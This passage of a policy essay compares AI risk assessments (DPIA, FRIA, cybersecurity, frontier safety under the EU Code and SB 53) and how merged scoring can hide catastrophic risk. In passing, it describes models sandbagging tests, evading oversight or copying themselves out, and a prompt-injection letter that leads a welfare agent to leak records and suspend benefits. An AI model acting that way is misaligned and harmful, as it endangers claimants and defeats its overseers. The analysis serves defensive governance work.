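- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
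- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks in all the areas that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers, such as major accidents, discrimination and the concentration of power. A risk on this list counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The developer considers what could cause each risk, such as a model's ability to evade oversight, its tendency to deceive or its access to tools. It then writes scenarios of how each systemic risk could arise.

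To analyse the risks, the developer gathers outside information, such as incident records and expert opinion, and evaluates the model. A poor score may only mean that the testers wrote bad prompts, or that the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. The Code therefore requires testers to bring out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as attackers in the scenario would have. It treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations.

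Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The developer can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer estimates the probability and severity of each harm, but its decision depends largely on risk tiers, which it defines mainly by what a model can do. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that help a trained biologist reproduce a known virus, and a higher one models that help a novice do so. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer must set tiers for the four listed risks, but can use other criteria for the rest if tiers don't suit them. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed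 something, the model improves later or someone gets around the safeguards.

Under the Code, the developer may go ahead only if each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. A good result on cyberattacks therefore cannot offset an unacceptable one on biological weapons. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, and withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary. But the developer defines and justifies what is acceptable, so a lenient developer could pass a model that a stricter one would hold back.

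The developer must explain its decision in a Model Report, including why the risks are acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. The report also contains the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can check the developer's interpretation. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Developers generally update the report for their most capable models every six months.

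The AI Office needs enough specialists to check such reports. In July 2025 the independent experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people.

The Code includes its own cybersecurity assessment, which covers the protection of the model's parameters, the numbers that someone would need to copy it. At a minimum, the developer must plan for attacks by insiders and by a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Possible insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. A model is exempt from these security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

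### SB 53's definition and framework

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. It must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's model must contribute materially to a single incident that passes the law's threshold for casualties or damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
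- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, the incident must involve both the large loss and one of these dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the number of casualties alongside the dangers as if any one of them were enough. The law's definition also excludes information that anyone can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the source is another AI model.

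SB 53 and the Code can treat the same risk differently. A model that helped a government mislead millions of voters would fall under the Code's risk of harmful manipulation, but it wouldn't fit any of SB 53's three dangers. A model that escaped its developer's control without causing large losses would still count as a loss of control under the Code. SB 53 would cover only the risk that such an escape could cause losses above its threshold.

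Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets and tests capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The bill's digest, as published by the news organisation CalMatters, lists national and international standards among the framework's subjects. SB 53 does not set a level of risk above which release is forbidden. Its main constraint is that a large developer must follow its published framework.

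### The assessments on the same points

The table uses the Cyber Resilience Act for cybersecurity and the EU Code for frontier safety.

| Point | DPIA | FRIA | Cybersecurity | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Processing of personal data | One deployer's use of a system | A product and its updates | A model, across its possible uses |
| Who could suffer harm | People whose data the controller processes | People and groups affected by the use | Users and connected systems | The public |
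| Main evidence | Data flows, legal reasons, past breaches | The deployer's process, provider's figures, error rates by group | Attack tests, code reviews, component lists | Capability tests, scenarios, expert judgement |
| Probability | Likelihood and severity of each risk | Part of the definition of risk, but no set scale | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness | An estimate in words or numbers, alongside capability tiers |
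| What stops the project | No necessity, or a ban by the authority | Nothing in Article 27 itself | An unmet essential requirement | Any unacceptable systemic risk |
| Who can read it | Controller, and the authority if it asks | Market surveillance authority | Maker, and authorities that ask | AI Office |

Probability is the hardest point to compare. For biological weapons, where a figure can't be calculated from past records, the Code allows developers to use a rating such as "moderate" or "unlikely". With capability tiers, a developer can hold back a model without knowing how probable an attack is. A developer and a city could both write "moderate" when the developer means a worrying test result and the city means a few wrongly stopped payments a year.

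*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) questions whether numbers are suitable for assessing risks to rights. It argues that AI affects things people can't readily quantify, such as dignity and autonomy, and that different groups see the same risk differently. It proposes that assessors move from general scenarios to specific ones, and ask in each which legal duties the system might breach and which rights it would advance or harm. Where rights conflict, assessors weigh them by proportionality and revise the conclusion if new facts emerge.

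For the welfare agent, this would make the assessor explain why finding more errors justifies investigating more innocent families, which a score of 3 out of 5 can hide. But two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions, and Ferrigno and colleagues leave a formal model of their method to later work. Error rates would still help, since an assessor can't weigh the harm to innocent families without knowing roughly how many would be investigated.

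### Harms that each assessment can miss

A DPIA can miss harm to people's rights when a system uses no personal data. Suppose the city also uses AI to decide which districts ambulances should serve first, based only on anonymous totals of past emergency calls. If recent immigrants call less often because they don't know the number or fear the cost, the system may send fewer ambulances to their districts, and people there could die waiting. The GDPR wouldn't require a DPIA, but the AI Act lists systems that set priorities for emergency services as high-risk, so the city would need a FRIA.

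Product security may not cover misuse by someone with permission to use the system. A caseworker could log in and use the agent to look up a former partner's claim. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but the caseworker is an insider who is authorised to use the agent. The product might limit which files each caseworker can open, but the city has to set those limits and check the logs. A DPIA should identify the problem as illegitimate access. The provider's general risk management must also consider foreseeable misuse, so the security team shouldn't assume that someone else has dealt with it.

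A model can pass every frontier safety test and still treat individuals unfairly. Capability tests cover the most dangerous things a model can do, but the welfare agent may do harm in ordinary use, for instance by flagging single parents twice as often as other claimants with equally accurate claims. The Code mentions discrimination and biased models, but it counts a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to the most advanced models. A simple statistical program trained on the same past case files could produce the same bias, so the developer could reasonably leave it out of its systemic risk assessment. The city would then have to find the bias through its FRIA.

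The city, in turn, can't test whether the model has dangerous capabilities. It could ask the agent how to make a chemical weapon and receive a refusal, but this would show only that the safeguards worked for that question. Under the Code, evaluators should have specialist knowledge, substantial computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. A welfare office has none of these, and it has no right to read the Model Report. Its assessments can record the agent's model and version and refer to any summary the developer has published, but it has to rely on the developer and the AI Office to assess the catastrophic risks.

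## Looking for risks that fall between separate assessments

The city may find a harm in its FRIA that it overlooked in its DPIA, but some risks escape both. A safeguard against one danger can create another, an attack can spread between systems, and each assessor can leave the same problem to a colleague. These risks are the best reason for consolidation, because assessors can miss them even when each does a competent job.

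### How a safeguard can create a new risk

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, studied this problem in medicine and environmental policy. They distinguish the "target risk", which a measure aims to reduce, from any "countervailing risk", which the measure raises. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives the example of passenger airbags, which by early 1997 had saved 164 lives in the United States and killed 32 children. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Wiener calls a "smart" airbag a "risk-superior" solution because it could do better on both counts.

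Countervailing risks differ in kind and in who bears them. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of Graham and Wiener's book, sets out their four types of countervailing risk. The table applies these types to the welfare agent.

| Type | New risk | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same kind | Same people | The city logs every lookup to prevent leaks of claimants' details, and the log leaks |
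| Substitution | Different kind | Same people | The city deletes income histories for privacy, and the agent wrongly flags more claimants |
| Transfer | Same kind | Other people | The developer adjusts the scores to protect single parents, and the agent wrongly flags more self-employed people |
| Transformation | Different kind | Other people | The developer stores conversations to catch would-be weapon makers, and exposes claimants' medical details |

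Wiener's basic rule is to choose the measure with the largest ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the fall in the target risk and ΔCR is the rise in countervailing risks. Suppose one measure prevents 100 injuries and causes 30, while another prevents 80 and causes 5. The second is better because it prevents a net 75 injuries rather than 70, but an assessor who looked only at the target risk would choose the first. Wiener also subtracts the cost of the measure. He accepts that different kinds of harm don't reduce to simple arithmetic, but argues that people who refuse to compare them choose arbitrarily.

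Wiener blames fragmentation for most of the neglect. His main evidence is a Harvard study of over 30,000 hospital records in New York, which found that treatment had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays. Physician error caused only 28% of those injuries. From this and other hospital research, he concludes that the most important cause was poor sharing of information between departments, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that the patient is allergic to it. He extends the point to government by analogy, and calls for proper studies of how often regulation has such side effects.

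### Safeguards that conflict

The developer may want to keep conversations with the agent to detect misuse. An attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions over several weeks, so the developer can catch more by keeping a longer log. But the GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and these conversations may mention claimants' debts and illnesses. A frontier safety assessor would list the log as a safeguard, while the city's data protection officer would list it as a risk and a security assessor would list it as another database to protect.

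EU law often imposes both duties without specifying how to balance them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments to the AI Act, bans certain systems that generate intimate images without consent. Its recitals suggest that providers could track and report misuse, but "in full compliance with" privacy law.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives more specific advice on a similar conflict under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. A platform may need to check users' ages to protect children, but the results are personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to avoid age checks that clearly identify users, and not to store ages permanently on the basis of the DSA's child protection rule alone. This comes close to a risk-superior solution, since a platform can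 keep children out without building a register of users' ages.

Reviewers assessing the agent's log together would ask what misuse it must help detect, how long that misuse takes to show, and who needs to read the text. The developer might scan conversations as they happen, keep suspicious ones for a year and delete the rest after a week. It would then miss some slow attacks, so someone would still have to decide how long to keep each group of conversations.

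#### Using sensitive data to test for bias

The 2026 amendments let the city use claimants' ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects, to check the agent for bias. The permission is in the new Article 4a of the AI Act and covers bias that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Besides strict necessity, the article sets six conditions:

- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work;
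- technical limits restrict reuse, and the data has state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the city controls and documents it;
- no other party receives or can see the data;
- the city deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the city's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

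The article permits deployers to test for bias but does not require them to. The EU's data protection authorities examined the proposal in January 2026. The EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026) reports that they supported simpler rules as long as these did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. The law firm Reed Smith lists bias testing among the points the authorities addressed.

The hardest choice is how much data to use. Suppose the city tests the agent on 500 accurate claims, 25 of them from an ethnic minority, and the agent wrongly flags 10% of the majority's claims. At the same rate, it would wrongly flag two or three of the minority's claims. If it flags five, the minority's rate is twice as high, but an agent that treated both groups equally would still flag five or more about one time in ten. With 5,000 claims, the same gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but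 the city would hold ethnicity data on up to 5,000 people. A FRIA assessor has reason to want the larger sample and a DPIA assessor the smaller one.

The conditions also create practical problems that each assessor might miss when working alone. The developer has to correct the agent, but the city can't share the ethnicity records with the developer. The city can share error rates for each group instead. If the developer later replaces the model, the city may already have deleted the data it needs to repeat the test. A joint review would therefore settle the sample size, who holds the data, when to test again, and what the city will change if it finds bias. The city has no good reason to collect the data if it wouldn't change anything in response.

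#### Publishing test results

Claimants and other cities have an interest in knowing how easily someone can mislead the agent, but so do attackers. A FRIA assessor would favour publishing the results, while security and frontier safety assessors would want to withhold details of attacks that work, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

Assessors in a joint review would ask who needs which details. The public can learn what kinds of attack the developer tested and how often they succeeded. Cities that use the agent need to know which functions to switch off. Only the authorities and the people repairing the agent need the exact text of an attack. Secrecy can also cause harm, because a city that doesn't know about a weakness can't protect its claimants from it.

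#### Defences inside the model

Some conflicts arise in the model itself, so an assessor can't find them by reading documents. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, so that it becomes harder to fool. *Amulet* (2025) cites research showing that this training can also make a model less fair and more vulnerable to privacy attacks, and presents software for testing for such side effects.

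Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest in *SoK* that many of these side effects depend on how much a model memorises its training data or fits it too closely. For example, a defence that increases memorisation also helps an attacker extract personal details. They used this idea to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported the predictions. This is stronger evidence than an argument from hospitals, though it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a welfare agent.

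A developer could therefore pass a bias test in March, strengthen the model against attack in April, and in May sell an agent that is less fair than the model it tested, with valid test reports for both fairness and security. Reviewers in a joint assessment would ask which tests the developer repeated after its last change.

### Harm that passes through several systems

Suppose someone uploads a letter to the welfare office with an instruction hidden in it. The agent reads the letter that night, follows the instruction and opens other people's claims. It sends their details to an outside address, then uses its connection to the payment system to suspend their benefits.

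| Step | Assessment most likely to cover it | What that assessor may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden instruction misleads the agent | Cybersecurity | Which claimants the agent's actions can affect |
| The agent discloses other people's records | DPIA | That an outsider can trigger this without logging in |
| The agent suspends payments | FRIA | That one letter can affect thousands of claims |
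| The same trick works on other products built on the model | Frontier safety, if the developer tests for it | Which systems each customer has connected |

Each assessor could reasonably rate their own step low-risk. The security assessor may consider one misread letter a minor fault. The DPIA assessor may think a leak unlikely because staff need a password, and the FRIA assessor may expect wrong decisions to come one at a time, with a caseworker checking each. Together the steps could leave thousands of households without rent money, and no assessor would have rated that outcome.

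A joint review would start with the letter and trace how far the agent could get and what would stop it at each step. Those safeguards shouldn't depend on the model obeying its instructions. The hidden text competes with any order from the developer never to suspend a payment, but it can't change the result if the payment system rejects such requests from the agent's account. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies limiting an agent's privileges outside the model as one of the cybersecurity challenges particular to agents.

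The assessors need each other to design this remedy, because the security assessor knows that the limit has to sit outside the model and the FRIA assessor knows which payments a family can least afford to lose.

### Permissions that nobody assesses

An agent reaches other company systems through connectors, software links that let it search email or open files. *The FRIA is coming* (Kumar, 2026) reports that privacy, security and compliance teams can usually describe the model, the vendor and the intended use, but are much less sure what the system can reach once they connect it. They may not know whether it can search staff records, or whether it has broader access than the person using it. Kumar argues that these permissions often matter more than the model's design. His evidence is a few months of conversations with such teams, so it doesn't show how common the gap is.

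In the welfare office, the IT department might connect the agent to the city's document archive six months after launch. If the connector uses its own account with access to everything, a caseworker who can't open child protection files might still get a summary of one from the agent. The developer assessed the agent and the data protection officer finished the DPIA before the IT department added the connector. The FRIA describes how the office ranks claims, which hasn't changed. The IT department may assume that these assessments cover the archive.

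The law professor Buzbee calls a similar situation among public authorities a "regulatory commons". When many regulators could act on a problem but none has a remit that matches its causes and effects, each has an incentive to ignore it. His theory is about governments, but colleagues in one city have a similar reason to leave extra work to each other. The people at risk may also have nobody to represent them. Esty describes Graham and Wiener's idea of an "omitted voice", a group whose interests decision-makers overlook because it falls outside their remit. An example would be a family in the child protection archive that has never claimed a benefit.

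The EU amendments require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers what information and technical access they will provide. That agreement helps with components inside the agent but doesn't cover a connector that the city's own staff add. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The city could keep a similar list and add who approved each permission and which assessment covers it. In a joint review, assessors would then look for blank entries and check whether a new connection changes the agent's legal category. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent, which can become high-risk when a company integrates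 it into credit or insurance decisions.

### Whether exchanging findings would be enough

The permissions problem can be fixed mainly by sharing information. Once the archive connector is on a common list with a named owner, the data protection officer can add it to the DPIA and the security team can test it. The hospital evidence supports this modest remedy, since a doctor can see the allergies another department recorded without the two departments merging.

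Exchanging documents works less well for harm that crosses systems, because the assessor who finds a weakness has to realise it matters to someone else. A tester who sees the agent misread a letter might record it as a minor bug and tell nobody. The assessors could instead meet for an afternoon and follow one attack from start to finish, perhaps using a real incident. Each could then correct their own assessment.

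Conflicts between safeguards need a joint decision. Even if everyone knows that the developer wants to keep the log for a year and the data protection officer wants to delete it after a week, they still have to agree on a period. If the parties belong to the same organisation, its management can decide. The city and the developer are separate organisations, so they would have to set the period in their contract, within the limits of both laws.

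Sometimes legislators decide in advance, as they did in Article 4a. Wiener describes another case from American drinking water law. Chlorine kills germs but may cause cancer, so reducing one danger can increase the other. Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency has been able to relax its strictest feasible limit on one contaminant when that limit would increase other health risks, so that it can aim for the lowest overall risk. The agency is comparing two dangers to the health of the same people, but there is no such common measure for a log that exposes claimants' illnesses and might help prevent a biological attack. Whoever decides what to do with the log therefore has to give reasons that others can challenge.

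None of this requires a single form, scoring method or authority. Freeman and Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) argues that merging American agencies would not solve the problems of overlapping powers, and favours coordination, which can keep specialist knowledge and let agencies check each other. The law can require an agency to consult another, to respond publicly to its advice or to obtain its agreement before acting, and agencies can write joint rules. Consultation is enough to share a finding, but only a duty to agree or a joint rule makes agencies settle a conflict.

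EU law relies mostly on consultation. The EDPB expects authorities to consult each other when a case under one law raises questions under another. It also says that a very large platform that finds a systemic risk under the DSA will probably have to do a DPIA. The EU's amendments add a duty to cooperate between market surveillance authorities and the bodies that protect fundamental rights. If a system uses personal data, they also involve data protection authorities in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision before selling it. In mid-2026 the IAPP reported that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR, which could settle some conflicts in advance.

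Experts also disagree about how much power to give a central reviewer. Graham and Wiener wanted modest central oversight and rejected a "physician king" who would settle every trade-off. Esty found this too timid and preferred a small expert group with authority across agencies. A reviewer can also weigh the risks badly. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* criticises a leading method of comparing the risks of climate change with those of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. It finds that the method is inconsistent, plays down how different responses interact, and seems likely to encourage too much reliance on the technology. A city manager keen to launch the agent could bias a joint review in the same way.

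Joint reviews take time as well. Wiener advises decision-makers to stop when the burden of further analysis would outweigh the harm from the mistakes it could prevent, though he admits that nobody can know that point exactly in advance. For the welfare agent, a workable limit would be to bring the assessors together only when a change affects what data the agent or its developer keeps, which systems the agent can reach, how the model behaves, or what the developer publishes about its weaknesses. The responsible assessor can handle other changes alone.

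## How a merged assessment can hide a catastrophic risk

Assessors who meet to trace one attack return to their own assessments afterwards, but in a merged assessment one person or team divides its hours among all the risks, writes one document and often scores every risk on one scale. The assessor may spend too little time on a catastrophic risk, or may study it carefully and then combine the scores in a way that makes it look small.

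### How effort moves to the risk that is easier to check

Assessors have reason to spend their time where someone will check the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment to explain why employers seldom tie pay to results, even when they can measure some results well. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers would probably work harder on the basic skills in the test, but they might take the time from creative thinking or spoken expression, which the test leaves out.

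In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task (task 1) and an unmeasured one (task 2). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured performance. If the employer wants some work on both tasks, the best reward is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the error in measuring task 1. When the tasks compete for the same time, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward falls, and it falls further the more the unmeasured task is worth.

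Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in an extreme case it is best to offer no bonus. In their example, a builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without any care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

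The employer can also split the tasks between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that each task should be one person's responsibility, with the hardest-to-measure tasks going to one worker and the easiest to the other. The employer can then reward measurable work strongly without tempting anyone to neglect the rest.

Privacy work resembles the tested skills, because a data protection authority can compare a DPIA with the list in Article 35, notice that the legal basis is missing and impose a fine. But few readers could tell whether an assessor spent four hours or forty on the risk that a model escapes human control. Public opinion may widen this difference. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about nearby harms, such as job losses, raise concern about AI more than talk of extinction does.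 An organisation that expects questions from the public will therefore prepare for ones about nearby harms.

#### An invented example with 200 hours

Suppose a developer gives one assessor 200 hours to write a combined assessment of the welfare agent and the model underneath. All the figures here are invented. The assessor wants to avoid criticism, and for each risk the expected penalty for poor work is:

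p × exp(−hours/50)

The penalty with no work is p, and every 50 hours of work cuts it by about 63%. The value of p is 0.5 for the legible risk, because a reviewer would probably notice a bad privacy section, and 0.05 for the catastrophic risk.

The assessor spends each hour on whichever risk will reduce the penalty more. At the start, an hour on the legible risk reduces the penalty by about 0.01, and an hour on the catastrophic risk reduces it by about 0.001. These reductions become equal only after 115 hours on the legible risk. The assessor then splits the remaining 85 hours evenly, for a total of about 158 hours on the legible risk and 42 on the catastrophic one.

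With a budget of 100 hours, the assessor never reaches that point, so the catastrophic risk gets no time. In this example, a manager who merged two assessments and halved the hours to save money would eliminate one of them rather than make both less thorough.

Stricter enforcement of privacy law would also reduce the time assessors spend on the catastrophic risk. If the expected penalty for ignoring the legible risk doubled to 1 and the rules on catastrophic risk stayed the same, an assessor with 200 hours would spend 25 hours on the catastrophic risk instead of 42.

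The assessor in this example is neither lazy nor dishonest. The value of p reflects how exposed the assessor is to criticism, which may have little to do with the danger to the public. If the developer instead gave 50 hours to someone who worked only on the catastrophic risk, that person could not shift any of those hours to the privacy section.

#### How far the model applies to assessors

Real assessors also care about doing the job well, and the exact hours depend on the formula. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff instead of outside agents on commission where they found individual sales hard to measure. This fits the model but doesn't show how risk assessors divide their time.

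The model also supports joint work when work on one task makes the other easier. C₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one. For example, a security tester who maps everything the welfare agent can reach has already done part of the rights assessor's job. Checking how long the city keeps claimants' records is much less useful to someone testing whether the AI model can help make a virus. Merging therefore makes more sense when the risks share evidence than when their assessments are just due at the same time.

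Holmstrom and Milgrom add that employers should restrict other activities most for people whose main work is hard to measure. Employers should exclude activities that attract too much of these people's time, even if those activities are worth more than some they allow. A developer could accept that privacy forms are valuable and still not assign them to the person who assesses catastrophic risks.

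The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers to allocate appropriate resources to the people responsible for systemic risk, but it doesn't set a number of hours. A developer that merges its assessments could set that number itself and forbid anyone to spend those hours on other risks.

### Agencies with several goals and the value of a second check

The same thing can happen to a whole authority. *Too Many Things to Do* (Eric Biber, 2009) uses the theory of competing tasks to explain why public agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure or conflict with their main mission. The United States Forest Service can count the timber it sells far more easily than it can measure the health of a forest. An authority that received every kind of AI assessment could report how many DPIAs it had checked, but would struggle to show that it had made a catastrophe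 less likely.

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that overlapping agencies can protect a government in the same way that a spare part keeps a machine working when the main part fails. Supporters of consolidation usually treat duplication as waste, a view Landau questioned. Jonathan Bendor developed Landau's idea in *Parallel Systems* (1985), using American public transport agencies as cases.

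The benefit of a second assessment depends on the two failing for different reasons. Suppose two assessors each miss one danger in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one danger in a hundred. If half of each assessor's misses come from the same faulty test report, both will miss about one in twenty, so the second assessment adds much less protection.

Some duplication is useful, unlike the kind that Graux and colleagues criticise. A company gains no protection from typing the same system description into four forms, because any mistake in it appears in all four. It does gain protection when two people with different training judge the same danger, particularly if one of them runs new tests. The company can therefore share the description across forms and still pay for a second judgement on the risks that would do the most harm if missed.

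### How scores can bury a catastrophe

Multiplying risk ratings can hide a catastrophic risk even when the assessor has plenty of time. In the invented example below, an assessor scores four yearly risks from the agent and its model by rating each one's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood × severity | Score |
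|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breach | 30% | €2 million | €0.6 million | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Discrimination | 10% | €5 million | €0.5 million | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Intrusion by an attacker | 20% | €3 million | €0.6 million | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | €100 billion | €10 million | 1 × 5 | 5 |

On these scales, a likelihood of 1 means less than 1%, 3 means 5% to 15%, and 4 means 15% to 50%. A severity of 3 means a loss of €1 million to €10 million, and 5 means a loss of more than €100 million.

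The average score is 11 without the catastrophe and 9.5 with it, so including the catastrophe makes the system look safer. Yet the catastrophe accounts for €10 million of the €11.7 million in expected loss, or about 85%. The highest score is 12 in both cases, so a manager who looks only at that score can't tell whether the catastrophe was included.

The problem comes from the scales. The catastrophe would cost 50,000 times as much as the privacy breach, but its severity score is 5 and the breach's is 3. If the catastrophe's probability rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, its expected loss would grow from €10 million to €100 million, but its score would still be 5.

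The scores also mislead a manager choosing between safeguards. Suppose the budget covers either a safeguard that halves the chance of an intrusion or one that halves the chance of the catastrophe. The first lowers the intrusion score from 12 to 9 and reduces expected loss by €0.3 million. The second reduces expected loss by €5 million but leaves the catastrophe score unchanged, so the manager would have no improvement to report.

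#### What research on risk matrices found

A risk matrix is a table that turns likelihood and severity ratings into priorities. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) used mathematical analysis to show that typical matrices can correctly and clearly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of this reversal, involving fuel leaks and an American military standard.

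Cox found that when more severe hazards are also rarer, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. A combined AI assessment is likely to include both frequent small leaks and a very rare catastrophe. A matrix for privacy risks alone would cover a narrower range and might lead to fewer bad decisions.

Cox also found that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because the categories require personal judgement. Cox's mathematical argument shows that matrices can mislead organisations, but not how often they do so in practice. But Cox found little rigorous research showing that matrices improve decisions, although national and international standards had encouraged their use. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, extends the criticism to AI compliance and prefers the kind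 of risk measures banks use.

#### Comparing the rules for combining risks

The same four risks give very different results depending on how the assessor combines them.

| Rule | Without the catastrophe | With the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 11 | 9.5 |
| Highest score | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of scores | 33 | 38 |
| Expected loss | €1.7 million | €11.7 million |
| Non-compensatory rule | Three separate decisions | Four separate decisions, any of which can stop the project |

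Expected loss shows the catastrophe most clearly, but calculating it requires a monetary value for every harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that courts sometimes set such values. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a person €400 for unlawfully transferring their data abroad. At that rate, a leak affecting 5,000 claimants would cost €2 million. But compensation in one case is a poor guide to how a leaked medical history affects someone's life, and there is no accepted monetary value for the loss of democracy or the rule of law.

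A non-compensatory rule avoids the need to weigh different risks on a common scale. The developer sets a separate limit for each risk, so a good result on privacy can't make up for exceeding the limit on biological weapons. Specialists in fundamental rights similarly advise against averaging across different rights. The Code applies such a rule to systemic risks, but it also lets developers express each risk as a matrix. A badly designed matrix could still make an unacceptable risk look acceptable, even when that risk is assessed separately.

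The rule has drawbacks. A manager can't use it to decide which of two acceptable systems is better, and a limit that is too strict would keep a useful system off the market. Someone also has to set the limits, and under the Code the developer does. Expected loss is still helpful for smaller choices, such as which of two privacy safeguards to buy.

#### Looking at severity first

The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of probability and severity, which most people would read as multiplication. Gasiola and colleagues argue that multiplying the two can hide an extremely severe harm, because the harm can count as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough.

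They propose a "severity-first" reading, in which an assessor begins with the severity of the possible harm and estimates its probability only if the harm is severe enough. An assessor who began with probability would discard the catastrophe in the example before considering how severe it was. Their main evidence is the Act's list of banned practices. With some exceptions, the Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely each use is to cause harm. Probability becomes relevant later, when a provider argues that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk.

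This is an interpretation of how the Act classifies AI systems, and Gasiola and colleagues don't apply it to combined assessments. They also don't specify how severe a harm must be to pass the first step. But the approach would suit a combined assessment, because an assessor can judge how bad a catastrophe would be without knowing how likely it is.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the definition of probability that suits it. An assessor who counts only past events assigns zero probability to anything that has never happened, including any AI catastrophe. A company could also collect less data to observe fewer harms. Other methods start from a prior estimate above zero or use the upper end of the plausible range. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that assessors report estimates under several definitions.

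The choice of event matters just as much. If the agent wrongly stops a benefit once in every 10,000 claims, the risk sounds small, but in a city with 50,000 claims a year the agent would make this mistake about five times a year.

For catastrophic risks, a similar choice can make the danger look negligible. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing the €100 billion catastrophe this year, and 10,000 organisations use it equally. Each organisation's share of the probability is one in 100 million, and its share of the expected loss is €1,000. Each could truthfully report a trivial risk, even though the total expected loss is €10 million. A combined assessment should therefore take the probability for the whole model from the developer, rather than ask each city for its share.

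### When a guessed probability outweighs everything else

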